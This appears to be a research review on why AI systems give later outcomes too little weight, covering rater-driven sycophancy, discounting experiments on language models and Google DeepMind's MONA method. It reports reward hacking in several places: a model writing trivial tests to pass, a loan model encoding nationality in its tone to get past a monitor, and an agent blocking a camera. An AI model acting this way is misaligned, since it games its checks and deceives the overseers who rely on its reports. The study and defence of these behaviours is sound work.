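The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is more specific. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

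The tests before release had a blind spot similar to the training's. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version. The results were good, as one would expect if the model had learned to earn thumbs-up. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and released the update because users seemed to like it.

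The episode is clearer evidence of a problem with approval ratings than of a problem with short time horizons. Finding the flattery didn't require a longer evaluation window, since it was visible after two days of wider use and someone checking the answers for it could have found it before release. OpenAI's phrase "short-term feedback" fits a rating given seconds after an answer, but a user may click thumbs-up because they enjoy agreement or believe the praise, neither of which requires impatience.

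### How a weaker anchor affects rater myopia

If raters give later outcomes too little weight for any reason, strengthening the anchor has the opposite effect from the one it had with short-sighted demonstrators. In the anchored-policy formula, the demonstrators set the starting log-odds of waiting, and training adds the score for "wait" minus the score for "now", divided by β.

Earlier, the demonstrators favoured "now" and the score was correctly higher for "wait", so lowering β helped. Suppose instead that the demonstrators are fairly patient and wait 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), as people who discount at about 0.83 would with the earlier noise level (τ = 0.2). The raters discount at 0.7, and their score is 0.5 higher for "now".

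| Anchor strength β | Chance of waiting: short-sighted demonstrators, correct score | Chance of waiting: more patient demonstrators, short-sighted raters |
|---|---|---|
| No score, pure copy | 7.7% | 73% |
| 1 | 24% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 18% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

Weakening the anchor from 1 to 0.1 almost eliminates the demonstrators' myopia in the middle column. In the last column, the same change turns a system that usually waits into one that almost never does, because there the demonstrators have better judgement than the raters and the anchor preserves it.

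This can happen even when raters disagree. Under the usual method for turning comparisons into scores, a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer "now" to waiting in about five comparisons out of eight. At β = 0.1, training on this modest majority produces a system that chooses "now" 98% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would measure the gap more precisely but would not make it smaller.

The shopping experiment showed a similar pattern. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. A model generally moves further from its reference policy with more training, as it does with a weaker anchor. But the experiment compared stages of training rather than values of β, and the customers' mistake was a false belief, not myopia. To test the prediction about myopia, researchers could train several systems on the same ratings with different anchor strengths,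 then measure how often each one recommends the option with the later benefit.

Such a test could also help a developer find out whether a short horizon comes from the reference policy or the score. If the system becomes more patient as β falls, the score ranks patient options higher and the reference policy was making the system less patient. If the system becomes less patient, the short horizon comes from the score. The result is harder to interpret when the score has other errors. For example, if the score overrates an option like "gamble", the system can choose it so often at low β that it waits less, even though the score ranks "wait" above "now".

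When both the demonstrators and the raters are short-sighted, no anchor strength helps. With the middle column's demonstrators and the last column's raters, the system waits less than 8% of the time at every value of β. The developer would need better demonstrations or better scores.

A general-purpose model may face both situations in the table. For example, programmers might demonstrate quick fixes that a good automatic test penalises, while users reward career advice that sounds exciting and turns out badly. At β = 0.2, the model would be patient about code and hasty about careers, and at β = 1 it would be the reverse. The best compromise is about 0.52, where the model waits only slightly more than half the time in each. To do better, the developer would have to use a different anchor strength for each kind of task, which requires knowing whether the demonstrators or the raters are more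 short-sighted for each.

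## Time horizons measured in language models

A language model could pick up a short time horizon from human text or from raters' scores. Researchers have looked for short horizons by asking models to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later, and by having them run simulated businesses where early decisions affect much later results.

### Choices between sooner and later money

Psychologists often measure people's discounting with a test of 27 questions. One of them offers $31 today or $85 in a week. Under the hyperbolic formula, the two options are equal when

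k = (85/31 − 1)/7 = 0.25 per day

so someone who takes the $31 has a k above 0.25, and someone who waits has a k below it. Each question has its own threshold, and the person's k is the value that best fits all 27 answers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave this test to several models in 2026. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, had a discount rate of 0.0025 per day. The 8-billion-parameter version had a rate of 0.0016, as did a Claude model and a Gemini model. The researchers used a human rate of 0.013, from the control group in a 1999 study of heroin users. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth $93 to $95 today to the models and $72 to the people.

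Two earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 units of a survey currency in one month and a larger amount up to three years after that, with interest of between 5% and 200% a year. GPT-4 chose to wait only 16% of the time, which implies a discount rate of roughly 170% to 220% a year. When the choices were in dollars, its rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in the studies of people that Goli and Singh cite. GPT-3.5 chose to wait 22% of the time whatever the interest rate, so no discount rate can describe its choices.

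Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum now. They first checked whether each model preferred some money later to no money, and whether it valued the $1,000 less as the delay grew. Six models failed, and four of these, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, sometimes chose $0 now over money later. The three that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all discounted future money more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment.

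The table puts most of these estimates on a common scale, which suggests that the apparent increase in models' patience between 2023 and 2026 has another explanation.

| Who chose | Estimated rate | $100 in 30 days is worth | $100 in a year is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Claude and Gemini (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k = 0.0016 per day | $95 | $63 |
| Qwen3 4B (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | k = 0.0025 per day | $93 | $52 |
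| GPT-4 in 2023, dollars (Goli and Singh) | 119% a year | $94 | $46 |
| People, 27-question test | k = 0.013 per day | $72 | $17 |
| People, studies cited by Goli and Singh | 4% to 30% a year | $98 to nearly $100 | $77 to $96 |

Over 30 days, GPT-4 in 2023 was about as patient as the models tested in 2026. The human figures differ far more, so whether a model looks patient depends largely on which people it is compared with. (The last column is less reliable for the 27-question test, which has no delay longer than about six months.)

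The questions partly explain the gap between the human figures. The 27-question test uses sums below $100, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes this pattern in its review of earlier work. The test also offers the smaller sum today, so present bias can raise a person's k. Goli and Singh delayed even the earlier payment by a month to avoid this. A fair test of inheritance would have to give the same questions to a model and to people who resemble those whose text and ratings trained it.

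### Answers that change with the question

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the two Qwen3 models in a second way. They kept the immediate sum and the delay from each of the 27 questions, then searched for the later sum at which the model switched from "now" to "later", going up to 20 times the immediate sum. The median k was 0.018 for the smaller model and 0.057 for the larger one. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth $65 and $37 today, so by this measure both models look less patient than the people in the 1999 study. The larger model had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions, which makes its median especially uncertain.

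Memorisation may be part of the reason. The 27 questions are decades old, so the training text probably includes them and discussions of how people answer them. Ross and colleagues reworded the experiments they borrowed but still could not rule out that models were repeating answers from published studies. Searching for a switching point uses new sums instead of the published ones, so the model has no memorised answer to repeat.

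Asking the models to reason before answering made the results harder to interpret. The smaller Qwen3 model had switching points on 26 questions when it answered directly but on only 10 when it reasoned first, because it often chose the immediate money over every delayed sum offered. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that the $31 gave it "immediate access to the money". That choice implies a k above 2.7 per day, at which $100 in 30 days is worth about $1 today. When told to play a heroin patient, the same model chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose the delayed payment when it was $925. Its reasoning was nearly identical both times and argued for taking the money today, so the written reasoning is poor evidence of what produced the choice.

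Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-4. Goli and Singh found that it waited 34.5% of the time when it explained itself first, up from 16%, and that its discount rate fell to between 120% and 150% a year.

The order of the options can matter more than the delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. Testing only one order would have made the model look either very patient or very impatient. Order affected two larger models much less. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum 92% to 96% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose it 83% to 92% of the time.

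Some versions of the question added a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the $20,000 option could meet. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the researchers studied most closely usually chose whichever option came first. Swapping the options changed its answer in at least 94% of cases. Overall, it chose the larger sum about half the time because its choice depended on the order of the options, not because it was indifferent between the sums.

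Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made the sensible choice 95% to 100% of the time when given a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models were following a crude rule, because these models switched abruptly to the larger sum once the deadline reached ten years. But a model that reasoned correctly would also switch there, because that is when the larger sum starts to arrive in time. The order of the options began to affect the smaller Claude models' choices at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time, which is better evidence for a crude rule.

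With no deadline, GPT-5.4 responded consistently to the size of the reward. It chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 62.5% of the time, and it chose the two larger sums every time. Someone who discounts steadily at about 18% a year would be indifferent between the $20,000 and the $100,000, so GPT-5.4's choices fit a slightly lower rate. That is within the range of 4% to 30% that Goli and Singh cite for people. The estimate rests on one kind of question, but it is more meaningful than a discount rate for a model whose choices depend mostly on the order of the options.

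Inconsistent choices are common in other tests too. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. A consistent chooser should wait more often as the extra money increases. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

Studies also differ in the role the prompt gives the model. Goli and Singh told the model to act as a survey participant, while *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), which tries to change a model's time preference through its internal activations, has a user ask for advice about an offer. This difference could matter, because Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to losses differed between playing a senior citizen and advising one. Mazyaki and colleagues changed time preferences more directly, through instructions in the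 prompt. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when told to be future-oriented.

For many models, then, a single discount rate describes the model's choices on a particular set of prompts better than it describes the model in general. Models could still inherit their time horizons from people, because the training text comes from millions of people with different horizons, and a prompt may determine whose choices the model imitates.

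### Advice, behaviour and post-training

People's writing about waiting includes both advice and accounts of what they did, and the two can conflict. In the 1999 study, heroin users had a k of 0.025, nearly twice that of the control group. But when the larger Qwen3 model played a heroin patient and reasoned before answering, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions. It wrote about building better habits, and in the search for switching points it chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately.

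Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on writing about recovery from addiction, which emphasises self-control. If they are right, its answers reflected what people recommend to heroin users instead of what heroin users do. The smaller model behaved more as the human data would predict. When it answered directly, playing a heroin patient raised its k from 0.0025 to 0.0041.

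Goli and Singh's results hint that training text affects patience. They tested GPT-4 in 22 languages, ten of which, including German and Mandarin, let speakers talk about the future without a special verb form. Some earlier research found that speakers of such languages save and plan more, and GPT-4 was also slightly more patient in them. Because the same model answered in every language, the text it had learned from in each one is a plausible cause. But the confidence intervals for the two groups of languages touched when GPT-4 answered directly and overlapped when it reasoned first, and the ranking of individual languages changed with the method.

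Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would give better evidence about where a horizon comes from. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. If a base model were impatient and its post-trained version patient, the impatience would have come from the text and post-training would have removed it. If only the post-trained version were impatient, the impatience would probably have come from the ratings, example answers or rewards used in post-training.

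Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people in psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted each response. Base models almost always did better than their post-trained versions. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These gaps are small, but in Alibaba's Qwen family the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

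The experiments include studies of delay discounting, and the gap appeared in every domain Binz and colleagues compared. However, their measure cannot show whether the base or the post-trained models were more patient. It is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual choice), so a lower score is better. Suppose people wait half the time. A model that gives waiting a 50% chance scores 0.69, while models that give it 80% or 20% both score 0.92. A worse score after post-training could therefore mean the model became either too patient or too impatient to match people.

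Binz and colleagues think post-training may overwrite human biases because it rewards correct answers. They also found that overconfident predictions cannot fully explain why post-trained models scored worse, because these models were also worse at identifying which choice a person would make.

Centaur, a model that researchers trained on human choices from a large collection of earlier experiments, predicted people's choices better even in tasks it had not seen, with an average gain of 0.28 standard deviations. This supports one part of the inheritance claim, that habits learned from human choices can carry over to new situations. The gain is an average over many kinds of task, so it does not show that time preferences carry over.

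Changing the post-training can also affect some time-related choices without changing others. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with reasoning on and off, and a later version trained only to answer directly. Without a deadline, all three chose the larger sum 96% to 99% of the time. With a deadline, the original model without reasoning chose the larger sum more often as the deadline got later, from 34% at three months to 92% at five years, even though that sum could not arrive by the deadline. At deadlines of one to five years, the later version mostly chose according to the order of the options. All of these models had already been post-trained, so the comparison cannot show whether their shared preference for the larger sum came from the pretraining text. To find out, researchers would need to give the base model the same questions, with the options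 in both orders.

### Goods already on order

Business simulations test what models do when their own earlier decisions have delayed results. In the Beer Distribution Game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer. Each player decides how much to order every round, and the goods take two or three rounds to arrive. Holding too much stock costs money, and running out costs more. In an experiment that Sterman published in 1989, people tended to ignore goods already on the way. They kept ordering more while stock was low, and had too much once all the orders arrived.

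Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had teams of language models play this game for 20 rounds. Some teams used DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or both, and others used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or both. The researchers ran each combination 32 times. They then fitted a version of Sterman's regression to the orders:

order = a₀ + a_I × stock + a_R × orders from the customer + a_S × goods just received + a_N × goods on order + a_t × round + error

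A player with more stock should order less, so a_I should be negative. Goods on order will soon be stock, so a_N should equal a_I. If a player gives too little weight to goods on order, a_N will be closer to zero than a_I. For example, if a_I is −0.5 and a_N is −0.1, ten extra units in stock reduce the next order by five, while ten extra units on order reduce it by only one.

In every team, a_N was greater than a_I (p < 0.001), as in earlier studies of people. Jiang and colleagues report p-values for this test but not the coefficients, so the result shows only the direction of the error. The error appeared even in teams made up entirely of GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, which they chose for stronger reasoning. These teams still managed their stock better overall. The DeepSeek-R1 team's total cost was 487, compared with 751 for DeepSeek-V3, and the GPT-5 team's was 567, compared with 642 for GPT-4.1.

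This kind of myopia resembles limited planning depth more than time preference, because the game does not discount later costs and the missing goods arrive within a few rounds. Lack of information is not the main cause, since the models were shown their own incoming deliveries. In the standard version, they were instructed to rely only on local information, which may have discouraged them from thinking ahead. But the error persisted when they were shown everyone's stock and instructed to make the decisions that were best for the whole chain.

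Jiang and colleagues describe the error as a human bias that the models replicate, but two of their comparison systems made it without any human data. These reinforcement learning systems learned only from the simulation's rewards, and both gave goods on order too little weight (p < 0.001 and p = 0.021). A simple rule that subtracts incoming deliveries before ordering did not make this error. Something about the game seems to lead learners into it, so a language model could make it without copying people. The models may still have learned it from human text, but their resemblance to human players is not enough to show this.

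### A company run for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a much longer task, in which a model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. Research takes days or weeks to improve the product, and poor service causes customers to leave later. The score is the cash left on day 500, and the simulation ends early if the company runs out of money.

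Most models did badly. Each model had three attempts, and only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best attempt with more than $1 million. Even these three did worse than a program that followed fixed rules.

Some of the models' decisions look short-sighted. Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending fairly early to protect its cash. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things at first and gained a large customer base. It became passive once it had built up some cash, and by the middle of the simulation it had no customers left. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the simulation and kept a smaller customer base throughout.

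Caution could also explain why a model protects its cash, because bankruptcy ends the simulation. The score ignores earnings after day 500, so a research project that costs $10,000 on day 450 and earns $30,000 after day 500 would lower it, even though the project would be worthwhile for a real company. Even a perfectly patient model should therefore stop investing near the end. This scoring rule could not justify losing all customers halfway through, unless the model had good reason to think that keeping them would cost more than they would bring in.

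Lack of skill is at least as likely an explanation as impatience. The models have to infer how satisfied customers are and how much they would pay from sales, cancellations and social media posts. Chen and colleagues found that models scored better if they were good at finding such hidden patterns, forecasting delayed effects and responding to competitors. A model that fails to predict that poor support will drive customers away may cut support even if it gives day 500 full weight, so its poor result would not show whether it had inherited a short horizon.

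The models' own forecasts could help separate these explanations. The strongest models wrote code to predict customer losses and future cash under different plans, and Chen and colleagues have published records of every model's actions. If a model correctly predicts that cutting support will leave it with less cash on day 500 but makes the cut anyway, that is evidence that it gives later results too little weight. If it wrongly predicts that the cut will leave it with more cash, it needs better forecasts, and making it more patient would not help.

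## Lengthening the horizon, and reasons to keep it short

A hospital's discharge system may send patients home too early because it copies hurried doctors, or because its records stop at discharge. Longer records would not change the doctors' habits, and the system would still lack data on readmissions if it copied doctors who took more time. A developer who wants the system to give later results more weight therefore has to find out first what shortened its horizon.

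### Testing for the source

The most direct test is to retrain the system on demonstrations from equally skilled people who are more patient, but a developer may not know any. The table lists four changes that are easier to make.

| Change | The system should wait more if the cause is | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the anchor | Demonstrators' habits in the reference policy | A fault in the reward can draw the system to an option like "gamble" instead |
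| Raise the training discount factor | A horizon that the developer shortened to limit estimation errors | With little data, the errors may return and swamp any gain in patience |
| Add examples of patient actions | Gaps in the data | The examples also change the reference policy, so even a pure clone waits more |
| Extend the evaluation window | Scores or records that stop before the payoff | An extension that still ends before step five changes nothing |

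The developer can test whether short-sighted behavior comes from a gap in the data or from a habit by giving the new examples only to the part of the system that estimates values and leaving the reference policy unchanged. Raising the discount factor won't reveal that raters are impatient if their scores are overall judgments.

Changing one thing at a time can fail to detect a system with two faults. Suppose the developer anchors a system to the noisier demonstrator (τ = 0.2) with β = 1 and trains it with a discount factor of 0.75. The table shows how often the system waits after each change.

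| Training discount factor | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 98% |

Weakening the anchor alone makes the system less patient, which looks like evidence that the demonstrators' habits aren't a cause. If only the discount factor is raised, the system still chooses "now" three times out of four. It takes both changes to show that the demonstrators' habits and the low discount factor were both making the system impatient.

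### Better demonstrations

Where habits or gaps are the cause, a few patient demonstrations can help a lot. With the more consistent demonstrator (τ = 0.05), no anchor strength made "wait" the top choice once "gamble" was available. Suppose a developer adds 100 examples of waiting to 10,000 of this person's choices, so that waiting makes up about 1% of the record. If the reference policy reflects this, "wait" becomes the system's most likely choice when β is between 0.18 and 0.29. Above that range the most likely choice is "now", and below it "gamble".

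These demonstrations should run all the way to the payoff. If they show only the decision to start waiting, the reference policy will still predict that people give up later, and the penalty for continuing will add up. They should also include cases where "now" is right, such as when the later prize is only 1.1, because demonstrators who wait every time would teach the system to wait however small the later prize is.

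A developer who can't collect new demonstrations can give more weight to records that turned out well in the long run. Suppose each record gets the weight exp(G/β), where G is its total discounted return at γ = 0.95. If every action has a fixed result, a policy cloned from the weighted data follows the anchored-policy formula. At β = 0.2, a policy cloned from the noisier demonstrator's weighted records waits 98% of the time instead of 7.7%.

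Weighting can't help where no demonstrator waited, and it also favors lucky outcomes. An option that returns 10 once in ten tries and otherwise nothing is worth 1 on average, the same as "now". But at β = 1, its records get an average weight of about 2,200, compared with 2.7 for "now", because the few lucky records get very large weights. Estimating the average result of each choice before weighting the records avoids this problem.

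Loosening the anchor makes most sense where somebody has measured delayed results well. In the earlier example of a model that writes code and gives career advice, no single β worked well for both. Setting β to 0.2 for code, where the score was right, and to 1 for careers, where the score was short-sighted, makes the model wait 98% of the time in code and 62% in careers.

Developers should also publish the intended discount factor and the length of a step. With a factor of 0.95, a reward a year away keeps 54% of its weight if a step is a month, but less than a hundred-millionth if a step is a day. Publishing both lets other people object, which matters most when demonstrators were impatient by preference and the developer has decided to overrule them.

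### Changing time preference inside a model

Researchers can also try to alter a trained model's time preference without knowing where that preference came from. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried this on the model they studied most closely, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell short-term answers from long-term ones by their activations, and it was right 99.2% of the time at the best layer. They then took the direction that separated the two kinds of answer and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model ran.

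Adding it at layer 22 with a strength of 50 had the strongest effect, multiplying the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. That would raise a 50% chance of the long-term answer to 77%. The classifier worked best at layer 26, but steering there had much less effect, so the layer where a preference is easiest to read is not necessarily the best place to change it.

The model's writing also shifted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the model's answers to 13 open questions, such as how a team should handle a major challenge, from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). The largest average shifts were 2.7 points towards the long term and 5.7 towards the short term. The researchers had not checked these ratings against human judgement, and the rating instructions gave weight to keywords, so an answer could score higher by mentioning resilience without recommending a more patient approach.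 In pilot runs, the output became incoherent at a strength of 60, so the strength could be raised only slightly above the level that worked best.

Steering also pushes towards waiting whether or not the wait is worthwhile. If the same push applied to a clone of the noisier demonstrator, it would raise the chance of waiting from 7.7% to 22%. But it would push the clone just as hard towards a later prize of 1.1, which isn't worth the wait.

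### Short-sighted on purpose

A longer horizon also adds risk when the reward is imperfect. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and a system that looks further ahead can do it through several steps that each seem harmless. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that this may make the problem worse in longer tasks, but leaves the question to future work.

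Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that keeps a system short-sighted deliberately. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training works as follows:

1. The system takes an action and receives any immediate reward.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
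3. Training reinforces the action according to the immediate reward plus this approval.
4. Rewards from later steps never count towards the action.

The system's own discount factor is therefore zero, and all its foresight comes from the overseer. In the running example, it waits only if the overseer values waiting at more than 1. TAMER depended on its raters in the same way, but Farquhar and colleagues use that dependence as a safeguard.

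A plan that corrupts the reward usually begins with a step that pays off only later, such as disabling a sensor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward reinforces that step. In MONA it doesn't, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the plan, as long as disabling the sensor looks no more useful than doing the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary system has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA system has an incentive to influence only those of the current step. A MONA system can still gain by misleading the overseer within that step, for instance with flattery.

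An anchor to demonstrators also restrains such plans. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the anchor's measure of distance is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. The "gamble" example showed the same weakness.

### Three test settings

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings they built to make reward hacking easy to see. In each of the two language-model settings, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

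In the coding setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a problem description, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and the program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA system wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward, but its programs did better on tests that neither system had seen.

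The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. The way the tests were scored may also have helped MONA. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, who worked on the method, agreed that trivial tests could score perfectly if only correctness counted. He thought the scoring model also slightly favoured thorough tests, and said the team had not run the experiment without this effect. MONA removed the incentive to choose easy tests, but an incentive to choose good ones still had to come from elsewhere.

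In the loan setting, a model had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary system still scored higher than cash flow alone allowed, because it had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA system scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching the labels made no difference.

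The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where a system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but a system that blocks the camera can score twice. MONA learned to push in one box. The system became more likely to block the camera as the researchers let it optimise over more steps. With less accurate approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, though even when the approval was very noisy, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

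These results are good evidence that passing later rewards back to earlier actions can cause reward hacking, and that stopping this can prevent it. They are weaker evidence about long tasks for language models, since the coding and loan tasks had only two steps.

### Approval that must not see the outcome

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer judges. In a variant of the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results when a separate, fixed model made the decision from each summary. The system soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the other model responded to the tone without being told to.

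This conflicts with the case for hindsight ratings. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce flattery, a hack that takes only one step, but warn that it can restore the incentive for multi-step hacks. They would keep outcomes out of approval and address flattery by other means. Hindsight seems the better choice for shopping advice, where a false claim about a television does most of its damage in one conversation. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent can tamper with its own measurements over many steps.

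A great deal of work can still go into deciding whether to approve an action. The overseer might imagine finishing the task personally, which is the safest option but rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Judging whether the system could make good use of the action allows more plans. A research team or a prediction market could look further ahead, but this introduces a new risk. For example, traders might notice that a loan summary concealed nationality, correctly predict that it would get a high score, and push up its approval without telling anyone why.

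Overseers can also be wrong about the future they imagine. Filan raises an example from Richard Ngo in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer imagines the rest. If the overseer expects the book to sell well but doesn't foresee that it will be propaganda, their approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan, even when the outcome is withheld.

### When a model learns to give the approval

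In most of the Camera Dropbox experiments, approval came from an exact calculation of the value of good behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with two classifiers trained on samples of behaviour. One predicted whether an action led to the intended result, the other predicted whether it led to hacking, and approval was the difference between their predictions. The table compares the best of these runs with results that Google DeepMind had released.

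| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

Heath confirmed the figures for the first two methods from the released data without repeating the full training. The learned version never hacked, but it also failed at nearly everything, so it had little chance to hack. With so little training and mostly single runs, the experiment cannot show whether longer training would improve the system or bring hacking back. One classifier had also learned from labelled examples of hacking, so the experiment did not test MONA's main promise, to prevent hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

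### Better approval or freer optimisation

An agent trained with MONA can miss plans that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, a baffling plan with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may have no way to tell which. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still find and fix those systems' hacks.

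MONA can do better than copying. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the next step, the system does at least as well as the expert. But the gain over a short-sighted expert may be small. Suppose waiting is a separate choice at each step, and the expert discounts at 0.7. The expert keeps waiting only when the 3 is at most three steps away. The system will wait from four steps away, because the expert would then wait for the 3. From five steps away, the expert would take the 1 after one more step, so waiting is worth only 0.95 and the system takes the 1 immediately. To get the system to wait from the start, the overseer has to judge what a patient successor could achieve, instead of what the expert would do.

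With that kind of approval, a system that optimises one step at a time can be more patient than one that plans ahead. Suppose the reference policy is the noisier one, which waits 7.7% of the time at every step, and β is 0.2. A system that plans for the correct reward completes the five-step wait less than 1% of the time, because it counts all the later penalties for departing from the demonstrators. A MONA system with patient approval weighs the full value of waiting against only one penalty at each step, and completes the wait about 97% of the time. This happens because the approval includes the same prize again at every step. The system would wait just as reliably if the overseer were wrong about the prize.

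A developer can also combine the two by letting the system optimise over a few steps and using approval after that. Farquhar and colleagues found that the safe number of steps in Camera Dropbox grew when blocking the camera required more boxes. But a developer won't usually know how many steps a hack takes, and a slightly longer horizon doesn't always improve results. In one of their examples, a system that optimises over one step scores 91 in total, while one that optimises over two scores −91 because it follows a reward that leads to a later loss.

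Another compromise takes later scores into account without adding them up. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that adding up scores for reasoning steps is a main cause of reward hacking with such scores, and that using the lowest future score instead greatly reduces it. A system then can't make up for one bad step with many that look good, which is what Knox and Stone's robots did when they circled for praise.

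In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimisation. The choice between them should depend on what can be measured. A company that records maintenance costs for years, in accounts that its coding system can't alter, has good reason to let the system optimise those costs directly. Career advice has no such record, so overseers' approval is the safer way to lengthen the horizon. If overseers are merely impatient, the developer can tell them which discount factor to use and give them more time to think. If they can't predict where a career change will lead in five years, their approval can't supply that foresight, and the system should tell the user that the long-term result is uncertain.
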